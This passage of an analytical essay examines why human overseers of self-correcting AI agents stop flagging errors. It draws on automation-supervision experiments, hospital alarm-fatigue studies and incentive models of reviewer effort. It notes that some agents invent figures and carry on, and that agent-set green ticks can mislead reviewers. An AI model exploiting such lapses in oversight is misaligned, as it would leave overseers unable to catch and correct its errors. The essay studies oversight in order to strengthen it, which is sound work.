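Small samples alone could mislead many overseers. If an agent corrects 95% of its errors, the chance that it corrects ten in a row is 0.95¹⁰, so about 60% of overseers who have watched ten errors will have seen all ten corrected. An overseer who concluded that the agent always corrects itself would stop flagging errors.

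Laplace's rule of succession gives a more careful estimate. It starts by treating every possible value of r as equally likely and, after s corrections in n errors, estimates r as (s + 1)/(n + 2). Ten corrections in ten errors give an estimate of 91.7%, which is too low to justify silence about an error that could waste an hour. The developer would need to see 28 corrections in a row before the estimate reached the 96.7% threshold.

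### Applying the lesson to the wrong errors

Even an accurate average can lead to bad decisions. Suppose nine out of ten errors are failed file reads, which the agent corrects 99% of the time, and the tenth is a false belief about the code, which it corrects 20% of the time. Overall, the agent corrects 91.1% of its errors. If an error that persists wastes 20 minutes and a flag takes two, silence looks better on average because it loses only 1.8 minutes per error. But silence loses an average of 0.2 minutes on a failed read and 16 minutes on a false belief, so the developer should ignore the failed reads and flag every false belief they notice.

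Staying silent about some errors only works if overseers sort errors in a way that matches the agent's behaviour. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) examines the hypothesis that people judge AI too much by features that matter for human performance. A person who solves hard problems can usually solve easy ones too, but a language model may do well on a difficult task and still miscount the letters in "strawberry". A developer who sees an agent repair a difficult bug may therefore expect it to notice a wrong file name, as a human colleague would. Duan and colleagues found that agents' corrections carried over to errors of the same type but hardly at all to others.

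Roth and colleagues found that a habit of not checking can carry over to a new task. The participants who compared the two incentives worked through three problems in turn. On the first trial of the first problem, 73% checked. By the end of that problem few did, because one of the other buttons always paid better than checking. The researchers then announced a new problem, and on its first trial only 46% or 38% checked, depending on the problem. Participants had no evidence about the new problem, so experience with the old one probably shaped their choice.

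### The human-AI contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that paying people to stay alert becomes more expensive as the AI improves. As the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative explains, reviewers of a reliable system spend their effort on outputs that are almost always correct. An organisation may then rationally delay using the AI, use it without review, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

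Suppose checking an output always reveals any error and takes effort that the reviewer values at $1. The employer pays a bonus for each output that turns out correct. If one output in ten is wrong, checking raises the reviewer's chance of earning the bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $10 for checking to be worthwhile. The minimum rises to $100 if one output in a hundred is wrong, and to $1,000 if one in a thousand is.

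Self-correction has the same effect. If a share m of runs contains an error and the agent corrects a share r of those, only m(1 − r) of the finished outputs are wrong. Raising r from 55% to 95% cuts that figure to a ninth, so the necessary bonus becomes nine times as large.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. When pay rises in a straight line with accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. Checking a random sample of outputs does not avoid this. More complicated schemes that depend only on accuracy also fail eventually, but their proven minimum payment grows much more slowly. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, it grows with the logarithm of 1/p. If the error rate falls from one in ten to one in a thousand, the first minimum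 becomes a hundred times as large and the second three times as large.

Their solution is to plant wrong AI outputs among the real ones and pay reviewers a bonus for catching them. The reviewer's incentive then depends on how often the employer plants errors, regardless of the AI's own error rate.

These mathematical results assume workers who care only about pay and effort, but many reviewers also care about doing the job well or fear being blamed for a disaster. The paradox applies mainly to noticing errors, rather than reporting them. A reviewer who has already seen an error knows that a flag will make a difference with probability 1 − r, which is much larger than m(1 − r) when errors are rare, so a correspondingly smaller payment is enough to get that reviewer to speak up.

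Other economists reach similar conclusions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) models investment projects in which people and AI do different tasks. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, which raises the extra pay needed to prevent shirking. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes earlier work by Susan Athey and colleagues on a related trade-off, in which giving an AI system more authority can make people less motivated.

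How hard reviewers work also depends on how good they think the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how mistaken views of AI capability affect workers' effort, and therefore whether a better AI improves the joint result. A reviewer who has never seen an error persist may put in even less effort than these pay calculations predict.

### The case that people are simply learning

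Much of the decline in flagging could be sound calibration, as people learn roughly how often the agent corrects its own errors and adjust to it. The developer in the shipping example had watched the agent correct thirty errors. By Laplace's rule, that puts r at 96.9%, just above the threshold for staying silent about an error that could waste an hour. If the thirty-first error was of the same kind and nobody else had a use for the note, staying silent was reasonable and the outcome was bad luck.

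Some evidence suggests that people can make such decisions well. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, asked 315 people to rate the gains and losses from driving decisions, then used those ratings to judge how other participants responded to an automated car's suggestions in a simulator. When drivers had more than 3.5 seconds, their choices came close to the best available given the car's accuracy. With less time, they tended to choose caution whatever the car suggested. But drivers were told how accurate the car was, so they did not have to learn this from experience, as most overseers do.

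Less effort can also be the right response to a reliable system. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when an AI's prediction was confident. Under the best policy the researchers could design, people did not handle those cases. People also gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. Overseers may therefore trust some systems too little even while putting less effort into checking them.

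Several observations could distinguish a calibrated overseer from one who has learned a distorted lesson. One is whether the overseer responds to the stakes. If a pilot project becomes a live payment system, L rises sharply, and a calibrated overseer should flag more often even though the agent makes the same errors and corrects them equally often. Someone who waits out of habit will flag no more than before.

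Another test is to tell overseers the true self-correction rate for each type of error. Those whose estimates were already right should hardly change their behaviour. Those who had relied on a few lucky cases should start flagging more of the errors that tend to persist. Overseers who already know the rates but see no personal benefit in flagging should not respond to the statistics, and should flag more only when they receive credit for the value of their notes to other people.

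The clearest difference may appear after an error persists. Suppose the developer has seen thirty corrections and then one failure. Laplace's rule lowers the estimate of r from 96.9% to 93.9%, so they should resume flagging errors that could waste an hour. They should continue until they have seen about 27 more corrections without another failure. Someone guided by the last few cases would also start flagging again, but would stop after a handful of corrections.

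## Controlled experiments with people supervising automation

Searches of the preprint and medical literature found no experiment that varies how often a system corrects its own errors and then counts how many of the remaining errors people flag. Existing experiments do not vary the self-correction rate, so they answer only parts of the question.

### Robots that sometimes free themselves

The experiment closest to this question used a robot that can sometimes get itself out of trouble. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore four tunnel systems. The robot hesitated at junctions, doubled back and struggled on slopes. In each run it eventually got stuck or failed to enter an unexplored tunnel. Participants could help once per run by marking a place on the map for the robot to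 drive to. The runs were recordings, so everyone saw the same behaviour until they intervened.

Jiang and colleagues sorted participants by self-reported experience into 11 novices, 11 intermediates and 5 experienced operators. Novices stepped in earliest, while the others waited until closer to when the robot needed help. Some said they were giving it time. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds while the robot was stuck against a wall because "it sometimes figures out an issue after that amount of time". An experienced operator who had stepped in later thought that the robot would probably have returned to an efficient route by itself.

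Waiting seems to have been good judgement here. The researchers continued each run from the moment of the intervention and measured how much of the tunnels the robot explored. It explored more with help from intermediate or experienced participants than alone. Help from novices made no significant difference, though they were about as confident in their interventions as experienced operators. In the one tunnel system where the robot had little trouble until near the end, it did better without help.

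Participants explained what they had seen, so the study can distinguish people who waited from people who missed the problem. But it cannot show that operators learned to wait by watching robots recover, because experienced operators also know more about robots in general, and the study did not measure the same people before and after they gained experience. The statistical test treats the 108 interventions as independent even though each person supplied four, so it overstates the certainty of the difference between the groups.

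Railway signallers who supervise automated route-setting show a similar pattern at work. *Understanding Is Key* reports that signallers who understood the automation better and trusted it more intervened less often and were more content to leave it unmonitored, which could reflect either sound judgement or habit.

People often step in when a system visibly stops making progress. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot while it learned three tasks, and they tended to take over when it stalled. Their corrections improved on the robot's own choice of action only 52% to 70% of the time. Supervisors who wait for a stall can catch a robot stuck against a wall, but they will miss an agent that invents a figure and carries on, as in the desktop runs that Hu and colleagues examined, where most mistakes produced no visible sign.

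Bad experiences can make people step in sooner. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes users who stopped a web agent before it could make a mistake, particularly in tasks that errors had already forced them to repeat. By the same logic, people may well wait longer to step in when earlier errors corrected themselves, but the study did not test this.

### How long a failure keeps people alert

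Someone who judges an agent by its last few results should become careful after a failure and relax again after a few successes. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a relevant experiment in which 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct on one task, had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks on another, and failed the checks on the remaining task, where a comment pointed out the problem. Participants could read, test and edit everything, and they knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

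They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. They fixed 12 of 24 when the silent defect came straight after the visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

A single success may therefore be enough to undo the effect of a failure, but the 11 tasks came from only six people. Fading alertness would not fully explain the result. Participants who met the silent defect before the visible failure fixed it about 39% of the time. If the failure had made people more careful and the effect had then worn off, the six should have fixed defects at that rate, or about four of the 11. The tasks also varied in difficulty, with between 8% and 75% of participants fixing the defect. Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for this, but six people are too few to settle the matter.

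Learning about their own misses seems to have had a longer-lasting effect. After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had performed. In the second round, they fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, compared with 10 of 36 in the first. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent, and the share of defects they recognised rose from 31% to 54%. Practice may explain part of the improvement. In ordinary work, an overseer who lets an error pass may never find out that it persisted.

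The experiment is also unusually good at separating noticing from acting. Dissanayake and colleagues reconstructed what participants did in each of the 71 cases. In 65, participants made at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but many of these checks were too general to help, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

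Participants recognised only four of the 43 defects that stayed in the code and missed the other 39. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases. The experiment can therefore isolate failure to notice, which explains why nearly all of these defects went unflagged. It offered little chance to observe people learning not to intervene, because the agent had already finished and participants had no reason to expect it to go back and fix its code.

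Between them, 12 other regular users of AI mentioned all four reasons for silence in interviews. Some said they decided how closely to check based on the stakes. One described a habit: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another knew they were checking too little and called it a problem of discipline. A third said that when busy, they might not notice they had stopped checking. These accounts show that each reason occurs, but not how often.

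### Drivers who saw the object and hit it

The clearest case of people noticing a problem without acting on it comes from *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), a test-track study in Sweden. Drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle. The vehicle in front then suddenly changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag in the road. The automated car did not brake or warn the driver. Of the 76 drivers who faced this test, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

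The researchers had instructed all 76 drivers to supervise continuously and intervene when needed, and had told them that the car could not handle objects in the lane. Sixty had received detailed classroom training. Drivers who looked away too often or for too long got reminders during the drive. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not help, as 9 of the 30 with this requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it.

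In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) timed the same 76 drivers' reactions from video. After the test, each driver had rated how much they trusted the automation to handle the situation. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust. For each reaction, the table gives the median time from when it began to when the driver reached the object.

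| Reaction | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Visible surprise | 7.6 seconds | 7.3 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel (drivers not already holding it) | 1.2 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Steering | 1.1 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

The two groups showed surprise at about the same time, but high-trust drivers acted later. At the top speed of 70 km/h, a car would travel about 16 metres during their extra delay in steering. A third of the drivers who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never steered.

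Slow noticing may still have contributed to the crashes. Among high-trust drivers, those who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who avoided the object, although the difference did not meet the study's strict statistical standard. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) also examined the half hour before the test for 54 of the drivers. Those who looked at the road less, kept their gaze on a narrow area or responded slowly to reminders were more likely to crash.

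Pipkorn and colleagues cite interviews by Gustavsson and colleagues (2018) in which 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act, and 77% said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to do anything. The interviews took place after the drive, so the crash may have influenced what people remembered about their trust and expectations.

The experiment shows that most of these drivers did not simply fail to see the object. Indifference is also unlikely because the result was a collision, although the drivers knew they were on a test track with a safety driver in the back seat. Their instructions gave them no good reason to expect the car to brake. The remaining explanation is that they expected it to brake anyway, which resembles waiting out of habit.

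The 30 minutes of smooth driving may have created that expectation, but the experiment cannot prove it, because no comparison group drove a less reliable car or met the object after two minutes. Some drivers may also have arrived with too much faith in automation. The drivers had watched a car that made hardly any errors, not one that repaired its errors. Still, they were waiting for the system to deal with the problem itself, as a developer does when expecting an agent to revert a wrong edit.

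Other driving experiments do include a comparison. Pipkorn and colleagues describe one by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019), in which the car in front braked. Some drivers were using adaptive cruise control, which normally slows the car then but had silently failed. They braked later than drivers with ordinary cruise control, who knew they had to brake themselves.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared manual driving with a system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Drivers acted later when supervising, but the time at which they first looked at a hazard differed in only one case, which may have been due to chance.

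Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that this could happen because the brain keeps comparing what it sees with what it predicts, and people act when the mismatch becomes large enough. A driver who predicts that the car will brake would therefore wait longer to react as an object grows larger in view than a driver who predicts no help. An overseer who expects an agent to correct itself might similarly tolerate more wrong steps before objecting, although nobody in these experiments supervised such an agent.

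#### Silent failures in 2026 simulators

Two newer studies examine failures that come without a warning, but neither gave drivers a long reliable period first. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people drove in a simulator where the automation steered towards a motorcyclist once in each of eight automated trials. The researchers had told them beforehand that it might cause collisions. Because the automation failed in every trial, drivers had no opportunity to learn that they could safely wait.

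In the experiment, drivers reacted sooner and had more time left before a collision when they and the automation steered together through the same wheel than when the automation steered alone until they pushed against it. One participant felt less responsible when they could intervene but thought the automation could finish the manoeuvre without them. An overseer watching a self-correcting agent is in a similar position at almost every error.

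In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tried giving drivers better information on which to base their expectations. Each of the 48 participants faced six silent failures in a simulator. Depending on the group, the windscreen showed outlines around the objects the car had detected, the path it planned to take, both or neither. If a pedestrian had no outline, the driver could infer that the car had not detected the pedestrian and would not brake. The outlines improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, while showing the planned path increased their trust the most.

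The displays appeared to improve drivers' responses partly by making drivers more aware. The study therefore concerns what drivers notice and expect, and cannot isolate habit or indifference. Coding agents have no exact equivalent of a missing outline, but displaying an agent's current assumptions about the code could help a developer judge whether the agent is likely to correct itself.

### Approving a dangerous command

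Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would approve a dangerous command. The test was far larger than any of these experiments but shows less about why people stay silent. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was recognisable from the information available.

About 83% of testers already approved the command early in a session. Refusals later fell from about 17% to about 5%, so even if experience during the session caused the whole fall, it added only about 12 approvals per hundred testers. Testers may have brought the habit with them, since users of Claude Code approve 97% of such prompts in ordinary work.

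Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point in the session. If its position depended on how the session unfolded, the testers who saw it late may have been less careful from the start, because someone who approves everything without reading will reach the fiftieth prompt quickly, while a careful reader may never get that far. Refusals would then fall as the number of prompts rose, even if no tester became less careful. Randomizing the position would reduce this problem but not remove it if careful testers tended to have shorter sessions.

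The test cannot isolate any of the four reasons. Testers may have clicked without reading, approved out of habit, or seen the danger and not cared because the environment was built for the study and none of their own code was at risk. Some may have correctly judged that nothing dangerous would run. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Because the earlier prompts were mostly routine, the results are better evidence about approval fatigue than about learned non-intervention.

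### Matching responses to reliability

An alarm is much harder to miss than a wrong line in an agent's log, so researchers can use alarms to study the decision to respond with less interference from inattention. Bliss and colleagues (1995) reported that people tend to respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are right.

Psychologists call this probability matching. *Probability Matching as a Computational Strategy Used in Perception* explains it with a guessing game in which a green light comes on 70% of the time and a blue one 30%. Someone who always guesses green is right 70% of the time. A matcher guesses green on 70% of trials and blue on the rest, and is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

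For an overseer, matching would mean flagging a share 1 − r of errors, because that is the share that persists. If the overseer cannot tell which errors will persist, and c and L are again the costs of a flag and of a persisting error, the average cost per error is

(1 − r)c + r(1 − r)L.

Suppose a flag takes two minutes and an error that persists wastes an hour. If 55% of errors correct themselves, an overseer who matches that rate by flagging 45% of errors loses an average of 15.8 minutes per error, while someone who flags every error loses two. If 95% correct themselves, the matcher loses almost three minutes, only slightly less than someone who never flags. Matching does more harm at the lower rate because more of the ignored errors persist.

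*Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* discusses the idea that people who match are looking for patterns in a random sequence. This motive may be sensible, since people who match when there is no pattern do better than others when there is one. Duan and colleagues found patterns in agents' errors when they compared errors of the same type with errors of different types. An overseer who flags half the errors may therefore be trying to work out which ones persist. If so, the flags should increasingly fall on those errors, whereas a matcher who has found no pattern would spread them evenly.

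Alarm experiments of this kind can distinguish reluctance to respond from failure to notice, but a lower response rate could still come from judgement, habit or indifference. These experiments also usually use false alarms, whereas an error that an agent later corrects is a real error.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) found that people supervising an automated system missed more of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still did worse than people doing the task by hand.

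These experiments measure whether people detect failures, so they are mainly evidence about inattention. A consistently reliable system may get less scrutiny than an erratic one with the same average reliability. But the experiments varied how often the automation failed, whereas a self-correcting agent fails often and repairs the damage. Seeing each repaired error might remind overseers to keep watching, or it might teach them that watching is unnecessary. The experiments don't show which is more likely.

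### When a clearer record makes people more confident

If overseers miss errors because the record of an agent's work is too long, a clearer display should help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a series of studies with a web-browsing agent. In an early study, people supervised the agent through its normal interface, which listed every step. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. Participants found the record repetitive and tiring to review.

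The researchers then tried three kinds of summary, and a flowchart of the agent's process was the least effective. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably. A visible self-correction might similarly make a run look careful, but the study did not test this.

The final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants used either this display or the ordinary one to judge finished answers, half of which were wrong.

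| Result | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is just two judgements out of 48. The detailed results imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the gain came entirely from accepting more correct answers. They were faster when they caught an error, though the size of the speedup is uncertain with so few people. They were also more confident when they missed one.

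The display may have encouraged this by putting a green tick beside each requirement that the agent assessed as met, even when the assessment was wrong. An overseer who trusts the ticks is relying on the agent's assessment of its own work, which is least useful for errors the agent did not detect.

Participants had to say whether each answer was correct, so they could not stay silent out of habit or indifference. The study therefore measures only their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and shows that a more convenient record can leave that ability unchanged. In everyday use, where people do not have to judge each answer, the added confidence could also make them check less. Several participants said they would put less effort into checking outside the study.

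## Records of alarms that clear without action

Experiments on supervised automation last minutes or hours, but a developer may watch a coding agent for months. Hospital staff have far longer experience than experiment participants with problems that resolve on their own. Many of the alarms they hear are for real problems that pass before anyone arrives, and the monitors log every alarm.

McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021) measured something close to a self-correction rate at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota, in *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*. In one hour, three observers counted 179 of the unit's milder oxygen alarms, which sounded when a baby's oxygen level had been outside the target range for more than ten seconds. Of these, 131 stopped by themselves because the level had returned to the range, and in 128 of those cases the baby needed no help. Staff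 silenced the other 48, and in half of those cases the baby did need help.

At least 72% of these alarms therefore cleared without help, while 52% of the agent errors that Duan and colleagues examined corrected themselves. The alarm figures are rough because they come from one hour in one unit. The babies averaged 14 self-clearing oxygen alarms each per hour. At that rate, a nurse looking after one baby would hear about 170 in a twelve-hour shift.

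Alarms were just as brief in a Kenyan newborn unit. Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, logged 565,413 alarms from 49 babies there, and 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. They infer from these short durations that many alarms cleared without treatment, but they did not record what staff did.

### Alarms that nurses do not answer at once

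The fullest record of how nurses respond comes from a study of ten premature babies in a Dutch hospital. For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (2017), Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues fixed a small camera opposite the door of each baby's private room to take a picture every five seconds. Nurses carried handheld devices that received every critical alarm, so they could learn of an alarm without being near the room.

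The cameras captured 5,451 critical alarms. For the typical baby, a nurse was already in the room for about a third of the alarms. When no nurse was there, one came within 90 seconds in 26% of cases. The median response time was 55 seconds, but this counts only nurses who arrived within 90 seconds, so the typical delay was longer.

Most alarms ended before a nurse arrived. The most common kind, for low oxygen, had a median duration of 10 seconds, and three quarters ended within 22 seconds. Three quarters of the nurses who answered a low-oxygen alarm within the time limit took at least 38 seconds to arrive.

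The low response rate could reflect a harmful habit or skill in judging which alarms can wait. The nurses clearly distinguished between alarms. Compared with low-oxygen alarms, their odds of responding were 1.47 times as high for slow-heartbeat alarms and 0.35 times as high for ventilator alarms. They also came more readily to unstable babies. When the room had no nurse in it, a nurse came within 90 seconds for about 48% and 38% of alarms from the two babies who developed a bloodstream infection, compared with about 17% for a baby with chronic lung disease who set off 1,573 alarms.

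Response rates did not consistently fall as the number of alarms per baby rose, as they should have if every harmless alarm simply made nurses less responsive. Nurses responded to about 28% of the 1,284 alarms for the baby with the second-highest number, but to only about 10% of the 75 alarms for the baby with the fewest. Ten babies are too few to rule out an effect of exposure, and Joshi and colleagues did not include earlier alarms in their statistical model. A nurse's own exposure also depends on which babies they have looked after.

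Nurses who stayed away may still have checked the alarm from elsewhere. Of the 56 who answered a questionnaire, only 23% said they went straight to the room. Most looked at the handheld device first and then used other information, such as the baby's history or the trace on a screen elsewhere in the unit. If a nurse checked the trace and saw the oxygen level recover, the cameras would have recorded no response.

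Nurses were more likely to respond to alarms that lasted longer. Each extra 20 seconds multiplied the odds of a response by 1.15, so an alarm with a 26% chance of bringing a nurse within the time limit would have about a 35% chance if it lasted a minute longer. This pattern is consistent with some nurses waiting and going only when the alarm continued, though it does not establish that they did.

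But the same figure has other explanations. Longer alarms may come from more serious episodes that a nurse could recognise from the first reading. A nurse who arrives quickly and helps the baby also shortens the alarm, which would hide part of the link between long alarms and responses. And a nurse who deliberately waits 45 seconds before walking to the room may miss the 90-second limit and be counted as not responding. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know when each nurse decided to go, but a camera at the door shows only when they arrived.

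Waiting also carries a risk. Joshi and colleagues cite research that links low-oxygen episodes of more than a minute with later death or disability in very premature babies. A nurse who waits half a minute and then takes another half minute to reach the room has used up that minute. Joshi's team did not measure whether any unanswered alarm led to harm.

### Slower responses after more alarms

Studies that relate nurses' responses to their earlier exposure to alarms come closer to testing whether people learn to wait. In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. Each time a potentially critical type of alarm sounded with no staff in the room, they measured how long a nurse took to enter or look in. They compared this time with the number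 of non-actionable alarms from the same child over the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the past two hours | Intensive care, median | Intensive care, modelled | Ward, median | Ward, modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 2.8 min | 9.8 min | 7.7 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 5.3 min | 11.6 min | 11.5 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 8.5 min | 8.3 min | 15.6 min |

The modelled times come from a regression that uses all the response times, including the slowest. They rise with the number of alarms in both units, although the differences between the two higher groups could be due to chance. On the ward, the median was lowest after 80 or more alarms, and the slowdown came from the late responses. The slowest quarter of responses in that group took at least 57.6 minutes, compared with 17.8 minutes in the group with the fewest alarms.

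The intensive care results resemble oversight of a self-correcting agent more closely than the ward results do, because about 63% of intensive care alarms were for a real condition that needed no action. Another 24% were invalid, for instance because the child had moved. On the ward, 61% of alarms were invalid, so nurses there were mostly learning about false alarms.

A slower response could still be good judgement. If a child's last 80 alarms needed no action, the chance that the next one also needs none is 98.8% by Laplace's rule. The child's condition and the nurse's workload may also explain part of the slowdown, since the sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for either. A nurse who enters a room ten minutes after an alarm may also have come for another reason.

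Bonafide and colleagues could not test whether nurses also became slower to answer alarms that required action, because there were too few such alarms. The study therefore cannot show harmful learning.

Bonafide's team later recorded 11,745 alarms and judged 50 of them critical. HealthDay reports that nurses answered those 50 in about a minute on average, while they took 10.4 minutes or longer to answer half of all alarms. So nurses could still pick out the critical alarms while letting most others wait.

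Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that nurses took 5.5 minutes to respond to an alarm if an earlier alarm from the same child had required intervention, and 10.7 minutes otherwise. An overseer who has just seen an AI error persist should likewise become quicker to object. However, the children who had needed intervention were probably sicker, which would have been a good reason to hurry even without the earlier alarm.

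Nurses with less than a year of experience responded faster than their colleagues. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* quotes the researchers' suggestion that years of exposure to alarms that needed no action may slow people more than recent exposure does. But experienced nurses have also had longer to learn which alarms are harmless. Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of a shift, which looks more like tiredness than learning.

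Emergency department staff respond only slightly more slowly to severe alarms when there are many alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and milder ones in 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour added one second to the median for severe alarms, while only 4.8 extra alarms an hour added a second for milder ones.

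Even the larger effect is small, since 48 extra alarms an hour would add only ten seconds to a response time of more than two minutes. The difference between the two effects suggests that staff take the stakes into account, as calibrated overseers would. But confirming an alarm can involve only pressing a button, and staff might also be delayed by other work during busy hours. One nurse compared the alarms to "the boy who cried wolf" and said that people come to assume they mean nothing.

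An experiment can change the number of alarms without changing the patient's condition. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) had 30 nurses and nursing assistants look after mannequins. Half of them faced 18 alarms, ten of which needed no action, and responded to 68.9%. The others faced 11 alarms, three of which needed no action, and responded to 86.7%. Both groups had the same eight alarms that needed action. Since 68.9% of 18 is more than 12, the first group could have responded to all eight and skipped only alarms that needed no action.

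### Reminders that come back

Doctors and nurse practitioners also dismiss many written reminders from electronic health records. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 of these clinicians at a network of clinics in and around New York. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received nearly 1.3 million reminders about care such as vaccinations and diabetes tests. The typical clinician accepted 19% of them.

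Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. Repeats made up 16.5% of reminders for clinicians at the lower quartile and 35.1% at the upper quartile, so this effect alone would make acceptance about a third lower at the upper quartile. The number of patients or visits made no measurable difference, so a heavy caseload does not explain the pattern.

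These results compare different clinicians, so they do not show that anyone became less responsive over time. Ancker and colleagues also followed six new reminders from the month they first appeared. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, about flu vaccination for older patients, probably because patients seen later in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, and an earlier study by Embi and Leonard (2012) found that clinicians' response rate to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

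Clinicians rejected 88% of repeat reminders about a patient when they had rejected the first one, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. This could be habit, but a good reason for rejecting the first reminder often still applies to the repeats. Timing matters too, as these reminders usually appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, one participant described dismissing such alerts because they had opened the record to do something else.

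Unlike an error that an agent has corrected, a repeated reminder often comes back because nobody has done the task. Ancker and colleagues therefore provide evidence about repetition and overload, but little about what people learn from problems that resolve themselves.

### How nurses describe silencing an alarm

Interviews can help show what nurses were thinking, which response times cannot. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, interviewed 27 intensive-care nurses at three hospitals in southwest China. One did not check the patient first when the same alarm kept sounding for someone who had been there for several days: "I would just press the button to silence it."

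Others gave different accounts. One said some nurses glance at an out-of-range reading and let the alarm continue if the patient's vital signs seem unaffected. Another recalled mechanically muting a heart-rate alarm when very tired, and said with more energy he would have called the doctor or adjusted the alarm settings. In the first account, the nurses make a judgement, though perhaps a hasty one. In the second, the nurse noticed the alarm and knew what he should have done.

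One nurse told the researchers about a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure suddenly dropped. Somebody had silenced the blood pressure alarm, so staff did not notice in time. They resuscitated the patient, who did not recover as well as they had hoped. The account is second-hand and does not explain why the alarm was silenced, but it shows how silencing an alarm to stop harmless alerts can also cause staff to miss a dangerous one.

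The nurse who silenced repeated alarms had experienced a near miss. Most of one patient's alarms had been false, but then the patient's blood pressure really did fall. She had left the monitor's sound on and believed the patient might otherwise have died. She said alarms should never be turned off, although she often wanted to. Even though she knew the risk, she silenced familiar alarms without checking.

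Developers can do something similar by turning off an agent's notifications. This hides the agent's activity, so they can't judge whether the next error is different. A developer who only stops writing notes about wrong-file edits might still see the next one.

### Air traffic controllers and false alerts

Frequent false warnings do not always make people ignore real ones. Air traffic control systems issue a conflict alert when they predict that two aircraft will come too close. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 such alerts to see whether false ones led controllers to miss true ones or respond late, known as a cry-wolf effect. Between 28% and 58% of alerts were false, depending on the control centre.

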